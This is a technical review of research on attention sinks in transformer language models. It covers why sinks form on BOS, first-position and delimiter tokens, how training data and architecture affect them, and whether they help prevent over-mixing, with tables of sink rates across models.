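| Model | All layers, with BOS (%) | All layers, without BOS (%) | From the third layer, with BOS (%) | From the third layer, without BOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
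| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69 | 89.40 | 95.39 | 95.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.32 | 79.49 | 91.53 | 90.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.14 | 89.78 | 96.71 | 96.69 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45 | 1.87 | 87.91 | 1.92 |

From the third layer on, the Llama models have almost the same sink rate without BOS as with it. They behave like Barbero and colleagues' model trained with BOS before each document, and quite unlike the models trained with BOS always at the start of the sequence. This would make sense if Meta trained Llama 3 on packed documents with a BOS before each one. Barbero and colleagues cite the Llama 3 report as one source of intra-document masking, but the match is only indirect evidence of how Meta placed BOS.

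Llama-2-7B can form a sink on BOS or on an ordinary token in the first position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped BOS with the token at position 16 and found a sink at BOS in its new place. The first position, now holding an ordinary token, also kept its sink, with a rate of 92% compared with 93% before the swap. BOS therefore attracts attention because of its learned embedding, while an ordinary first token does so because of its position.

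Mistral-7B-v0.3's attention sink depends almost entirely on BOS. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* attributes this to sliding-window attention, which lets each token see only a fixed number of recent tokens. Later tokens in a long sequence can't see BOS, and the paper argues that Mistral therefore never learned a sink based on position. This explanation is weak, because when BOS is the first token, BOS and the first position leave the window together. Gu and colleagues also found a 75% sink rate in an earlier version, Mistral-7B-v0.1, on sequences they describe as consisting only of random tokens. If Mistral's developers began every training sequence with BOS, Barbero and colleagues' experiments would be enough to explain the dependence on BOS, without sliding-window attention.

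The loss results fit those experiments less well, though. Removing BOS lowered Mistral's loss slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, but ruined the small models trained with BOS in first position. Either Mistral's heads can work without a sink on these texts of up to 64 tokens, or the sink moved to another token. A sink rate measured only at the first position can't distinguish between the two.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* also trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with and without BOS. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36% with BOS and 10% without. After 100 billion tokens, it was 77% with BOS and 80% without, and the two models performed about equally well on standard tasks. In these models, BOS made the sink form faster but wasn't needed for a strong one. The gap between 91% and 65% that Barbero and colleagues found might also have narrowed with longer training.

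The paper explains the head start by splitting the gradient at the first position into a sum of two parts, one that pushes the first token toward becoming a sink and one that pushes it toward predicting the next token. After BOS, the best prediction is always the same distribution over opening tokens, so the model learns it quickly and the prediction part of the gradient shrinks. Without BOS, the best prediction depends on which token comes first, so the model has to preserve that token's identity, which conflicts with turning every first token into the same state.

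If predicting the next token at the BOS position interferes with forming a sink there, leaving that position out of the loss should strengthen the sink. The results were mixed. In runs of 20 billion tokens, excluding BOS from the loss lowered the sink rate at two of three learning rates and raised it at the third, using a threshold of 0.3. With a stricter threshold of 0.4, the rate rose at all three. In runs of 100 billion tokens, excluding BOS lowered the rate from 86% to 72% at the 0.3 threshold. BOS may form a sink sooner simply because its key is the same in every text.

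### Random and fixed opening tokens

Gu and colleagues tested what makes a token suitable as a sink by changing the start of every training sequence after packing. In some runs, they used tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and unrelated to the text. In others, they put the same token in the first, second or third position of every sequence. All the models had the small architecture with 80 heads.

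| Change to each training sequence | Sink rate on token 1 (%) | Sink rate on token 2 (%) | Sink rate on token 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18 | – | – |
| Random token 1 | 27.03 | – | – |
| Random token 2 | 20.99 | – | – |
| Random tokens 1 and 2 | 1.98 | 14.08 | – |
| Same token always first | 74.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same token always second | 0.00 | 69.03 | 0.00 |
| Same token always third | 0.00 | 0.00 | 69.64 |

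Making the first token random raised the sink rate by about seven heads. This fits the idea that a sink should carry little information, because the model loses nothing by ignoring a random word. It also fits the idea that predicting the next token competes with acting as a sink. The token after a random word doesn't depend on that word, so the best prediction is a fixed distribution, as it is after BOS. A constant key can't explain the increase, because the random word has no fixed embedding.

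The results with the fixed token show that being easy to recognise matters too. When the same token was always second, the first token lost the sink completely, although it was just as visible as before. The fixed token has one embedding for heads to learn and carries no information about the text. At the first position, it attracted 74% of heads, almost exactly the rate for the learned token that Gu and colleagues placed before the text in another experiment.

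Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, inserted a fixed mask token at different positions during pretraining. When the mask token was near the start, the sink formed on it, but from about position 16 on, the sink formed on the first token again. A mask token at position 16 is hidden from only the 15 positions before it, or 3% of a 512-token sequence, but that seems to be enough to bring the sink back to the first token. One explanation is that these early positions need a sink before the mask token appears, and once the model has learned to make one from the first token, later positions can use it too. Fu and colleagues did not test this.

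The rule fails when the first two tokens are random. The second token became the sink for about 11 heads and the first for only one or two, even though neither carries information about the text and the first is visible from one more position. The first is also still the only token that attends only to itself, which is the property that marks it as the sink in Llama-2-7B. Competition between acting as a sink and helping prediction doesn't explain the shift, because neither random token helps predict what follows it.

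Gu and colleagues don't explain this result. They also found that sinks tended to disappear as more random tokens were added, although any of those tokens should have worked as a sink. The change from one random token to two is probably too large to be noise, but these are single runs of a small model. Repeating the test with several seeds, and with learned position vectors instead of rotary encoding, would show whether the shift is general.

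### How much text a sink needs

In another set of runs, Gu and colleagues kept the number of training steps and the batch size fixed but reduced the amount of unique text from 5 billion tokens to 2.5 billion, 500 million, 200 million, 100 million and 50 million. Sinks disappeared as the amount of unique text shrank. Training went through the smallest set about 400 times, compared with 4 times for the largest.

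A model that sees the same text hundreds of times overfits, which means it memorises the training text and gets worse on new text. Gu and colleagues argue that overfitting didn't cause the loss of sinks, because the sink rate was already low before overfitting began. With 50 or 100 million tokens, the models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the sink rate stayed below 1% throughout.

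This argument isn't convincing, because sinks in the standard run also first appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The sink rate would have been close to zero before then in any case, so overfitting could still have stopped sinks from forming. Training on a small set with strong measures against overfitting would be a better test. If sinks still failed to appear, a shortage of varied text would be the more likely cause.

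Memorisation could also make the first token more useful. Fifty million tokens fill only about 24,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens. If packing cuts the data at the same places on every pass, the opening tokens help the model identify which memorised sequence it is reading, and ignoring the first token would make its predictions worse. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit the rule that sinks form on uninformative tokens.

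### Changing what later tokens can see

In prefix language modelling, the model receives the first few tokens and learns to predict only the rest. Gu and colleagues trained a model with a prefix of five tokens, which could all attend to one another. In each text, the sink formed on a single token, which had massive activations and could be any of the five. A GPT-2 model whose first ten tokens could all attend to one another had also formed its sink away from the first token, on the fifth.

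The rule predicts that the sink will form on one of the five prefix tokens, because every later position can attend to all of them, but it doesn't predict which one. The prefix is ordinary text, so one of its tokens may be less useful than the others, but Gu and colleagues don't report what determines which token becomes the sink.

Sliding-window attention instead reduces the number of tokens each position can attend to. With a window of $w$ tokens, position $t$ can attend only to positions $t-w+1$ to $t$. In a 2,048-token sequence with a window of 128, only 6% of positions can attend to the first token. Gu and colleagues found that these positions still used it as a sink, but later positions typically had no sink on the oldest token in their window.

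The oldest visible token is a poor candidate for a sink because the window moves forward one token at a time, so each token is the oldest for only one position. It also attended to earlier tokens when the model computed its vectors, so it lacks the distinctive state of a true first token. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Mistral-7B.

Small windows prevented sinks from forming at all, which is what we would expect if a sink has to be visible from many positions. But part of this effect comes from how the sink rate is calculated. In a text of 64 tokens with a window of 16, only 16 positions can attend to the first token. Even if they all gave it their full attention, its average over the text would be 0.25, below the threshold of 0.3, and no head can reach that threshold with a window shorter than 20 tokens. With larger windows, the metric doesn't rule out a sink, so a low sink rate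 is better evidence that the model didn't learn one.

Transformer-XL, an older architecture, also removes the reliable starting point, by carrying stored vectors over from one stretch of text to the next. The first token of a new stretch can therefore attend to the text before it. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu and colleagues report that sinks in Transformer-XL form on punctuation and other special tokens instead of the first token, and they attribute this to the training scheme.

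## Why do some sinks form on delimiters?

Many models have one sink on the first token and a second on a delimiter, such as a full stop or line break. Delimiters make good sinks because they are common, heads can detect them from their embeddings, and a model loses little by ignoring their content. Researchers can describe fairly well how a trained model turns a delimiter into a sink, but they know much less about how this develops during training.

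### Which models have delimiter sinks

In BERT, every token can attend to every other, so the first position has no special visibility, and sinks depend on the type of token. Clark and colleagues found that heads in early layers attend most to CLS (the marker that opens BERT's input), those in middle layers to SEP, and those in deep layers to full stops and commas. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention. A second version of BERT, trained on lower-case text, has a similar pattern, so the pattern probably isn't an accident of one training run.

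*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, by Sun and colleagues, gives the widest comparison of models that predict the next token. It sorts them by the tokens that carry massive activations, which usually accompany sinks.

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
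| First token, several delimiters and some words | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the delimiter's massive activations are in the same two coordinates as the first token's. The words in the last group, such as "and", "of" and "from", carry little meaning, though the group also includes the number "2" in some contexts, such as dates. In Mixtral, most of these tokens occur early in a 4,096-token text.

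Guo and colleagues found sinks on both the first token and the first delimiter in OLMo-7B, but only on the BOS token in Llama-3.1-8B, at least for prose. Delimiter sinks also occur in models that replace most of their softmax layers with linear attention. On a test text of two short sentences, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found large activations at the first word and the first full stop, which were sinks, but not at non-sink tokens.

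### How a full stop comes to resemble a first token

Llama-2-7B detects the first token by its attention output, which comes from that token alone. Sun and colleagues report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that delimiters attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so their outputs contain almost as little from other tokens. This happens even though a full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, which would normally make its output a mixture.

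Sinks on delimiters have been traced to RMSNorm. A delimiter's embedding points in almost the same direction as the learned gain, so multiplying the two gives an unusually long vector, which lengthens both the query and the key. Suppose the vector is three times the usual length, and all the delimiter's attention scores would otherwise be 1. Its score with itself rises to 9, but its scores with ten earlier tokens rise only to 3, so about 98% of its attention goes to itself. The feed-forward network that amplifies the first token then amplifies the delimiter too.

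This account doesn't explain why only the first full stop or line break becomes a sink in LLaMA2-7B. A later full stop has the same embedding and should also attend mostly to itself, so something else must prevent the amplification.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the amplification that produces massive activations to a single coordinate of the feed-forward network's input, which is coordinate 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. In one random five-token sequence, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. When they fed the network random vectors, massive activations appeared if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in either of two other coordinates.

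Mao and colleagues also dispute the earlier account's assumption that the SiLU gate barely changes its input at these tokens, which was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. Their test in Llama-3.2-1B compares first tokens with later random tokens, not with delimiters. Measuring the corresponding coordinate at successive full stops in LLaMA2-7B would show whether the second full stop fails to reach the required value.

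### Secondary sinks

Some sinks form deeper in the network than the first token's sink. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, call these secondary sinks. Primary sinks form in the same layer as the first token's sink and last as long. LLaMA2-7B-Chat had only primary sinks, at the first and eleventh tokens of one example, so the delimiter sinks of the LLaMA2 models are probably primary.

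Wong and colleagues ran one model's reasoning traces for competition mathematics problems through models from 11 families. They counted a token as a sink if its residual-stream vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's. Some of their results over 30 traces are below.

| Model | Layer where the first token becomes a sink | Layer that creates most secondary sinks | Secondary sinks |
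|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | – | 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 4 | 12 | 68,709 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 22 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4 | 22 | 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 9 | 7,662 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 9 | 33,727 |

The number of secondary sinks ranges from zero to more than 2,000 per trace, and nearly all of the models that have them are Qwen models or derived from Qwen models. Wong and colleagues say these sinks arise mainly in middle layers. That is true of Qwen2.5-14B, where they form at layer 22 of 48, but in Qwen3-14B most form at layer 9 of 40, soon after the primary sink.

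Many secondary sinks aren't on delimiters. In Qwen3-14B, line breaks make up 20% of secondary sinks and commas 4%, while the digits 0, 1, 2 and 9 together make up 32%. The inputs were mathematical texts, which may explain some of the digits.

The best evidence on how these sinks form comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, where 75 tokens became sinks at layer 22. Their vectors had little similarity to the first token's before that layer's feed-forward network, but the network's output for them pointed almost exactly in the first token's direction. Wong and colleagues then found the main directions in which the inputs of 250 sink tokens varied, and fed these to the network one at a time. The network mapped several of these perpendicular directions to the same sink direction.

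Earlier layers prepare the tokens for this step. By layer 19, the tokens that would become sinks already formed a cluster separate from other uninformative tokens. Replacing a future sink's activations with those of an average token often prevented the sink from forming, more reliably in later layers.

The length of the feed-forward output is closely related to what happens next. The longer it is, the more attention the token receives compared with the first token, and the longer the sink lasts, from 2 to 22 layers. Wong and colleagues say that the length determines both, but their evidence is a correlation. The link with lifetime also follows partly from their definition of a sink. If a token's vector consists of a sink component of length $s$ and a perpendicular remainder of length $r$, its cosine similarity with the sink direction is

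$$\cos\theta = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+r^2}}$$

This stays above 0.95 only while $s$ is more than about three times $r$. Later layers keep adding to the remainder, so the value takes more layers to fall below the threshold when the sink component is longer.

The first token's sink is weakest in the middle layers, around where the secondary sinks appear. Wong and colleagues suggest that the secondary sinks compensate for this decline. That may be true for some tokens, but the secondary sinks in their main example are at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. Because attention is causal, tokens before position 1,120 can't attend to any of them. A more direct test would be to prevent the secondary sinks from forming and measure whether attention returns to the first token.

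### What makes a delimiter suitable

Clark and colleagues suggested that delimiters become sinks partly because they are frequent. CLS and SEP occur in every BERT input and are never masked during training, and full stops and commas are the most common tokens after "the". Training has more opportunities to learn a distinctive key and a small value for a frequent token. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) also found that punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200 attracts attention in proportion to its frequency in the training data. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because "the" is more common than full stops or commas and isn't one of BERT's main sinks.

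A delimiter is also easy to recognise before the model has combined any information across tokens. Guo and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B that uses BOS as its sink. Of the other tokens in their test sentence, delimiters had the keys most similar to BOS's, and their values were smaller than those of ordinary words, though not as small as BOS's. So in this head, delimiters are the next best sink candidates after BOS, even though the model doesn't form delimiter sinks on prose.

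*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* proposes that delimiters are good places for sinks because they have little content. A massive activation obscures most of a token's original content, so the model would lose more information if the activation appeared on a name or a verb.

Guo and colleagues extend this idea to training data. Delimiters matter more in computer code than in prose, so a model trained on more code should be more likely to preserve them. They estimate that code made up at most 8% of Llama 2's training data and about 17% of Llama 3.1's. This would fit the finding that Llama-2-7B has delimiter sinks and Llama-3.1-8B does not.

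The other models fit this idea less well. LLaMA2-7B has a delimiter sink and LLaMA2-13B doesn't, although Meta describes the same data mix for both. OLMo-7B has delimiter sinks even though about 14% of its corpus, Dolma, is code (about 411 billion of roughly 3 trillion tokens), which is close to Llama 3.1's share. Nobody has yet tested the idea by training otherwise identical models on different amounts of code.

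### Do delimiters summarise the text before them?

Delimiters might instead attract attention because they carry useful information. A full stop comes at the end of a sentence, so it could gather the sentence's content for later tokens to read. Clark and colleagues doubted this for BERT, because heads processing the SEP token barely attend to the passage.

Evidence from decoder models also suggests that delimiters with massive activations hold little summary of the sentence. If a delimiter attends mostly to itself in the early layers, it collects little information from the sentence in those layers. After the amplification, its normalised vector is almost the same as the first token's, which leaves little room for a summary. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the words of their test text, many heads in OLMo-7B still divided their attention between the first token and the first full stop, even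 though the full stop no longer ended a sentence.

By contrast, *Think in Sentences* (2026) reports that inserting special markers between sentences improved language models' performance. The last token of each sentence attended much more to these markers than to an average token, and more than to ordinary full stops or line breaks. The paper interprets the markers as signposts that separate units of thought. But a sink would also attract this much attention, so the attention scores alone can't show that the markers carry a summary.

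Delimiters can also affect how a model uses other tokens. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-instruct had to look up an entry in a list of examples. Separating the examples with line breaks instead of spaces raised attention to the correct key by 25%. This suggests that the line break helps by marking a boundary, but not that it stores the preceding example.

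Some delimiters in a model could act as sinks while others summarise their sentences. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break has massive activations, so later ones could carry information about their sentences. Averaging attention over every full stop would mix the two kinds. The summary explanation is therefore weak for delimiter sinks, but it may explain why models attend to other delimiters.

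### When delimiter sinks form in training

The most direct evidence comes from Guo and colleagues' OLMo-7B checkpoints, where the combined share of attention on the first token and the full stop rises rapidly early in training. Because the two are combined, the rise doesn't show whether the full stop became a sink at the same time as the first token or later.

The two sinks also developed differently. The first token's residual-stream norm grew steadily through training, while the norms of the other tokens, including the full stop, settled at low levels. The value vectors of both sink tokens shrank in the original test text, but only the first token's did across the 128 Wikipedia snippets. The second sink in each snippet was the token with the next highest attention, so it wasn't always a delimiter. Still, these results suggest that a second sink in OLMo can form without the massive activations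 found at LLaMA2-7B's delimiters.

Chance may also affect where sinks form. McClendon and colleagues report that the sink's position varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, and wasn't always the first token. If the same is true of larger models, chance might explain the difference between LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, without any effect of size or data. Testing this would require training a model that sometimes develops delimiter sinks several times with different seeds.

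Secondary sinks must form before instruction tuning in at least some models, because the base version of Qwen2.5-14B already has them. Wong and colleagues link them to further training on mathematics, since Qwen2-7B has 7 and Qwen2-Math-7B has 68,709, and suggest that they support reasoning. But Qwen2-7B uses a rotary encoding base of 1,000,000 and Qwen2-Math-7B uses 10,000, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mathematical data. Training on reasoning traces doesn't always increase the number of secondary sinks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has slightly fewer than Qwen2.5-14B, and the distilled Llama-8B model has none.

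In their pretraining experiments, Gu and colleagues measured sinks mainly at fixed positions near the start of a sequence, so their results don't show when during training a full stop becomes a sink. Researchers could find out by plotting attention to the first token and to the first full stop separately across OLMo's public checkpoints, using longer texts in which the full stop appears at different positions.

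## Do sinks help the model?

Sinks probably help a model that uses softmax attention, because they let a head avoid mixing information between tokens when mixing would do harm. But models with another way to avoid this mixing perform about as well without sinks. Barbero and colleagues make the main case that sinks are useful, and even call them "necessary for effective long-context learning". In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues instead describe them as a by-product of training on short contexts.

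### Over-mixing and collapse

Over-mixing happens when attention averages broadly in many layers, which makes the tokens' vectors more and more alike. Barbero and colleagues connect it to two kinds of collapse.

Rank collapse happens as a model gets deeper. Let $V$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the tokens' vectors after the last layer. The model has rank collapse if, for some small $\Delta$,

$$\Big\|V - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top V\Big\|_F < \Delta$$

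which means that every token's vector is close to the average of them all. In a transformer without residual connections or nonlinear steps, this distance shrinks exponentially with depth.

Representational collapse happens as a text gets longer. If a text ends with two identical tokens and the text before them grows until $\|v_n - v_{n-1}\| < \Delta$, the model can hardly distinguish one copy of the final token from two.

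Rank collapse to within $\Delta/2$ implies representational collapse to within $\Delta$, because two vectors that are each within $\Delta/2$ of the average can't be more than $\Delta$ apart. The reverse isn't true, since the last two tokens can become alike while earlier ones stay distinct. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that rank collapse only really occurs in linear systems. Real models have residual connections, which preserve much of each token's own vector, so their tokens risk losing only some of their distinctness.

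### How a sink limits a token's influence

Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much token $j$'s final vector changes when token $i$'s input vector changes slightly. They prove that

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ limits how much any one layer can enlarge a change. A path leads from $i$ to $j$ in $L$ steps, and at each layer it either stays at the same token or moves to a later one. Each $\bar\alpha$ is an attention weight summed over the layer's heads, plus an extra term for staying in place, which comes from the residual connection.

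Consider three tokens in a model with two layers and one head per layer, where the extra term is 1. Token 2 can influence token 3 along two paths, because token 3 can attend to it in either layer.

| | Even attention | Sink on token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 2's weights on tokens 1 and 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| Token 3's weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Token 3 reads token 2 in layer 1 | 1.33 × 0.33 = 0.44 | 1.05 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
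| Token 3 reads token 2 in layer 2 | 0.33 × 1.50 = 0.50 | 0.05 × 1.10 = 0.06 |
| Sum over both paths | 0.94 | 0.11 |

The sink lowers the sum by a factor of about 9. If ten layers had the same weights, the sum would be about 80 without the sink and 0.96 with it, a factor of 83. Small differences in attention compound with depth, so Barbero and colleagues expect deeper models to need stronger sinks.

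The sink token's own influence increases, but this does no harm if the sink is a BOS token that never changes. A more serious limitation is that the bound is only an upper limit, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that the true influence falls. The proof also leaves out normalisation and treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can change where later tokens attend.

### Tests in Gemma 7B

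To test whether real models behave this way, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a short biography of Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best", which kept the number of tokens the same. They measured how much the vectors at other positions changed across the layers. The change spread much further when they removed BOS from the prompt. Attention maps also became much smoother without BOS, so each token mixed in more information from other tokens.

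They also gave the model addition problems with longer and longer lists of numbers. The tokens' final vectors stayed considerably further from their average with BOS than without it, and the gap grew with prompt length. The over-mixing account predicts this pattern.

One head in Gemma's first layer shows how a sink can limit mixing selectively. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to BOS. In the examined text, BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. The head therefore changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise, much like an if-else statement.

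The apostrophe head is good evidence that a trained head uses its sink. The tests that remove BOS are harder to interpret, because they show that Gemma depends on BOS, which does not prove that a model needs a sink. Barbero and colleagues' small models broke down without BOS when every training sequence had started with it, but models trained without BOS reached the same loss. A model that had learned to limit mixing in another way might contain the effect of a changed word just as well. The changed-word test also covers only one word in one text.

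### Context length and model size

The sum in the bound has more terms when there are more tokens, heads or layers. Barbero and colleagues therefore predicted that longer training contexts and larger models would lead to stronger sinks.

Barbero and colleagues pretrained models of about 120 million parameters with different context lengths, using 5 billion tokens for each model and the same number of tokens per step. Models trained on contexts of 128 tokens developed essentially no sinks. The sink rate increased with context length until it levelled off, while validation losses stayed similar. They take this as a sign that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long contexts. The result also shows that a softmax model can do without sinks when its contexts are short.

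Sun and colleagues found that maximum context length had almost no effect on the sink rate in their 7-billion-parameter models. The rate was 42.1% with a maximum of 256 tokens, 46.3% with 1,024 and 46.0% with 4,096. The two results may be compatible. The shortest context in these models was twice as long as 128 tokens, and they trained on 20 times as much text, so the effect could already have levelled off.

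A second result from Sun and colleagues is harder to reconcile with over-mixing. When they counted the loss only at late positions, few heads became sinks, and the sink rate was only 5.8% even when those positions ran from 2,048 to 6,144. If sinks protect against mixing over long contexts, these models should need them most. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction. But if the sink rate covers only early positions, it would miss any sinks that later positions use.

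For model size, Barbero and colleagues compared the three Llama 3.1 models, using a strict threshold of 0.8 for a sink head.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate at 0.8 (%) | Heads below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97 | 553 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49 | 1,357 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29 | 3,501 |

(The last column follows from the two before it.)

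The share of strong sink heads rises with model size, as predicted. The number of other heads also rises, and the largest model has over six times as many of them as the smallest. Because the strict threshold leaves out weaker sink heads, the larger models may have stronger sinks rather than more sinks.

This comparison can't show which property of the larger models matters, because they have more layers, more heads per layer and more parameters. Barbero and colleagues assume that Meta trained the three sizes as similarly as possible. Any difference in training length would also affect the result, because longer training raised the sink rate in Sun and colleagues' models.

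Sun and colleagues varied the attention heads separately. Going from 8 to 32 heads per layer raised the sink rate from 37.1% to 46.0%, which fits the bound. But the size of each head had a much larger effect. With 32 heads, increasing each head's dimension from 8 to 128 raised the sink rate from 4.1% to 46.0%. With the total dimension fixed, a model with 512 small heads had a sink rate of 11.0%, compared with 52.1% for one with 16 large heads.

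The bound doesn't include head dimension, so it can't predict this. Sun and colleagues attribute this to larger heads having more room to separate the sink's key from other keys. If so, the sink rate partly measures how easily a head can form a sink, and a higher rate in one model doesn't prove that it needs sinks more.

### Sinks and other sparse patterns

The over-mixing argument also assumes that broad attention makes tokens more alike. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, test this with normalisation and the residual connection included. They study a single attention step of the form

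$$Y(\lambda) = \beta Z + WZ\big((1-\lambda)I + \lambda A_u\big)^\top$$

where the columns of $Z$ are the normalised token vectors, $\beta$ is the strength of the residual connection and $W$ combines the head's value and output matrices. At $\lambda = 0$ each token attends only to itself, and at $\lambda = 1$ it attends evenly to every token it can see, which is the pattern $A_u$.

Whether the tokens become more alike as $\lambda$ increases depends on $W$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the head writes minus half of whatever it reads. With even attention, the head subtracts half the average from every token. This removes some of what the tokens have in common, so they become less alike. With $\lambda = 0$, the head halves each vector and leaves its direction unchanged.

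Such heads seem to be uncommon. In LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, Súkeník and colleagues found that more even attention made tokens more similar in most heads. This supports the over-mixing account for trained models. But these models learned their value and output matrices while they had sinks, so training put little pressure on those matrices to keep tokens distinct under even attention.

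The measurements support sparse attention in general rather than sinks in particular. A token can also avoid mixing by attending to itself, a pattern that Súkeník and colleagues call diagonal attention. In the three-token example, if tokens 2 and 3 kept 90% of their attention on themselves and divided the rest evenly, the sum would be 0.19, much closer to the 0.11 with a sink than to the 0.94 with even attention. A diagonal head still changes each token's vector, but it acts like a small feed-forward layer instead of passing information between tokens.

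Trained models often have diagonal attention, but sinks are more common. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, over a wide range of settings, a head can form a sink with smaller weights than diagonal attention requires. Training that penalises large weights should therefore favour sinks. This might help explain why moderate weight decay increases the number of sink heads, though nobody has tested that link.

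Over-mixing also doesn't always produce sinks by itself. In graph transformers, which apply attention to the nodes of a graph, representations similarly become less distinct as the model gets deeper. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (2026) finds that one of these models, GRIT, rarely forms sinks on molecules, and forms even fewer after training on larger graphs. Replacing its attention scores with ordinary dot products made sinks far more frequent. The comparison with language models is loose because a graph has no first token, but it suggests that sinks depend on how a model computes attention scores as well as on the pressure to avoid mixing.

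### Sinks as tags

A different proposal, from Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, is that some sinks mark tokens for later layers. They call this "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, the head adds the sink's value to all of them as a shared tag, and the tag stays in the residual stream until a later layer uses it.

They construct a two-layer model in which this works. Its input is a list of numbers containing one separator, and its task is to average the numbers after the separator. Each number $x_i$ has the vector $(x_i, -1)$, and the separator has $(0, -s)$. For large $s$, every number after the separator attends almost entirely to it in the first layer. The separator's value is $(0, s)$, so these numbers gain a large second coordinate. Adding the same value to the separator cancels its original $-s$. The second layer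 attends evenly to all tokens with a large second coordinate and averages their first coordinates. The result approaches the exact average as $s$ goes to infinity.

Zhang and colleagues write that averaging requires this mechanism, but their theorem shows only that a particular set of weights solves the task. It doesn't rule out other solutions.

The evidence from a real model is suggestive. In one layer-3 head of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, tokens attended to one of two sinks, and the head's outputs clustered by which sink the token attended to. Similar clusters were still present at layer 17. However, only tokens after the second sink can attend to it, so position in the text could also explain some of the clustering.

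They also compressed the model with three methods, each removing half of its weights. One method, OATS, keeps a low-rank part of each weight matrix, and it preserved sinks that the other two lost. On a test of exam-style questions, the three compressed models scored about the same without worked examples, but the OATS model's advantage grew as more examples were added to the prompt. Tags could explain this by helping the model keep examples apart, but OATS may also preserve other useful structure.

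A sink that tags tokens needs a value vector large enough to affect the tokens that attend to it, whereas a no-op needs a very small one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sinks that appear later in a text and depend on its content do this tagging, and that the sink on the first token works as a switch or a bias.

Image models seem to have both kinds of sink. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found some sinks with near-zero values and others that add much the same substantial vector to many positions. Adding output gates eliminated the first kind but increased the second. Adding a separate pathway for shared information along with the gates produced fewer sinks of the second kind than gates alone. This variant also scored highest on tests that require a prediction for each part of an image. The model apparently needs a different replacement for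 the function of each kind of sink.

### Similar performance without sinks

The best evidence that sinks aren't necessary is that models with very different sink rates can predict text equally well. The following 7-billion-parameter models from Sun and colleagues all have a perplexity of 10.0 or 10.1.

| Model | Sink rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GeLU feed-forward network instead of SwiGLU | 69.3 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 61.0 |
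| Standard | 46.0 |
| Gate for each head, the same for every input | 41.3 |
| Gate for each coordinate, based on the token's embedding | 31.1 |
| Gate for each head, based on the residual stream | 6.4 |
| Gate for each coordinate, based on the residual stream | 4.5 |

The results with gates also support the view that the function of sinks is to let a head adjust how much it contributes based on the context. A gate that is the same for every input barely reduces the sink rate, and one that depends only on the current word reduces it by a third. Sinks nearly disappear when the gate depends on the residual stream, which also reflects the context.

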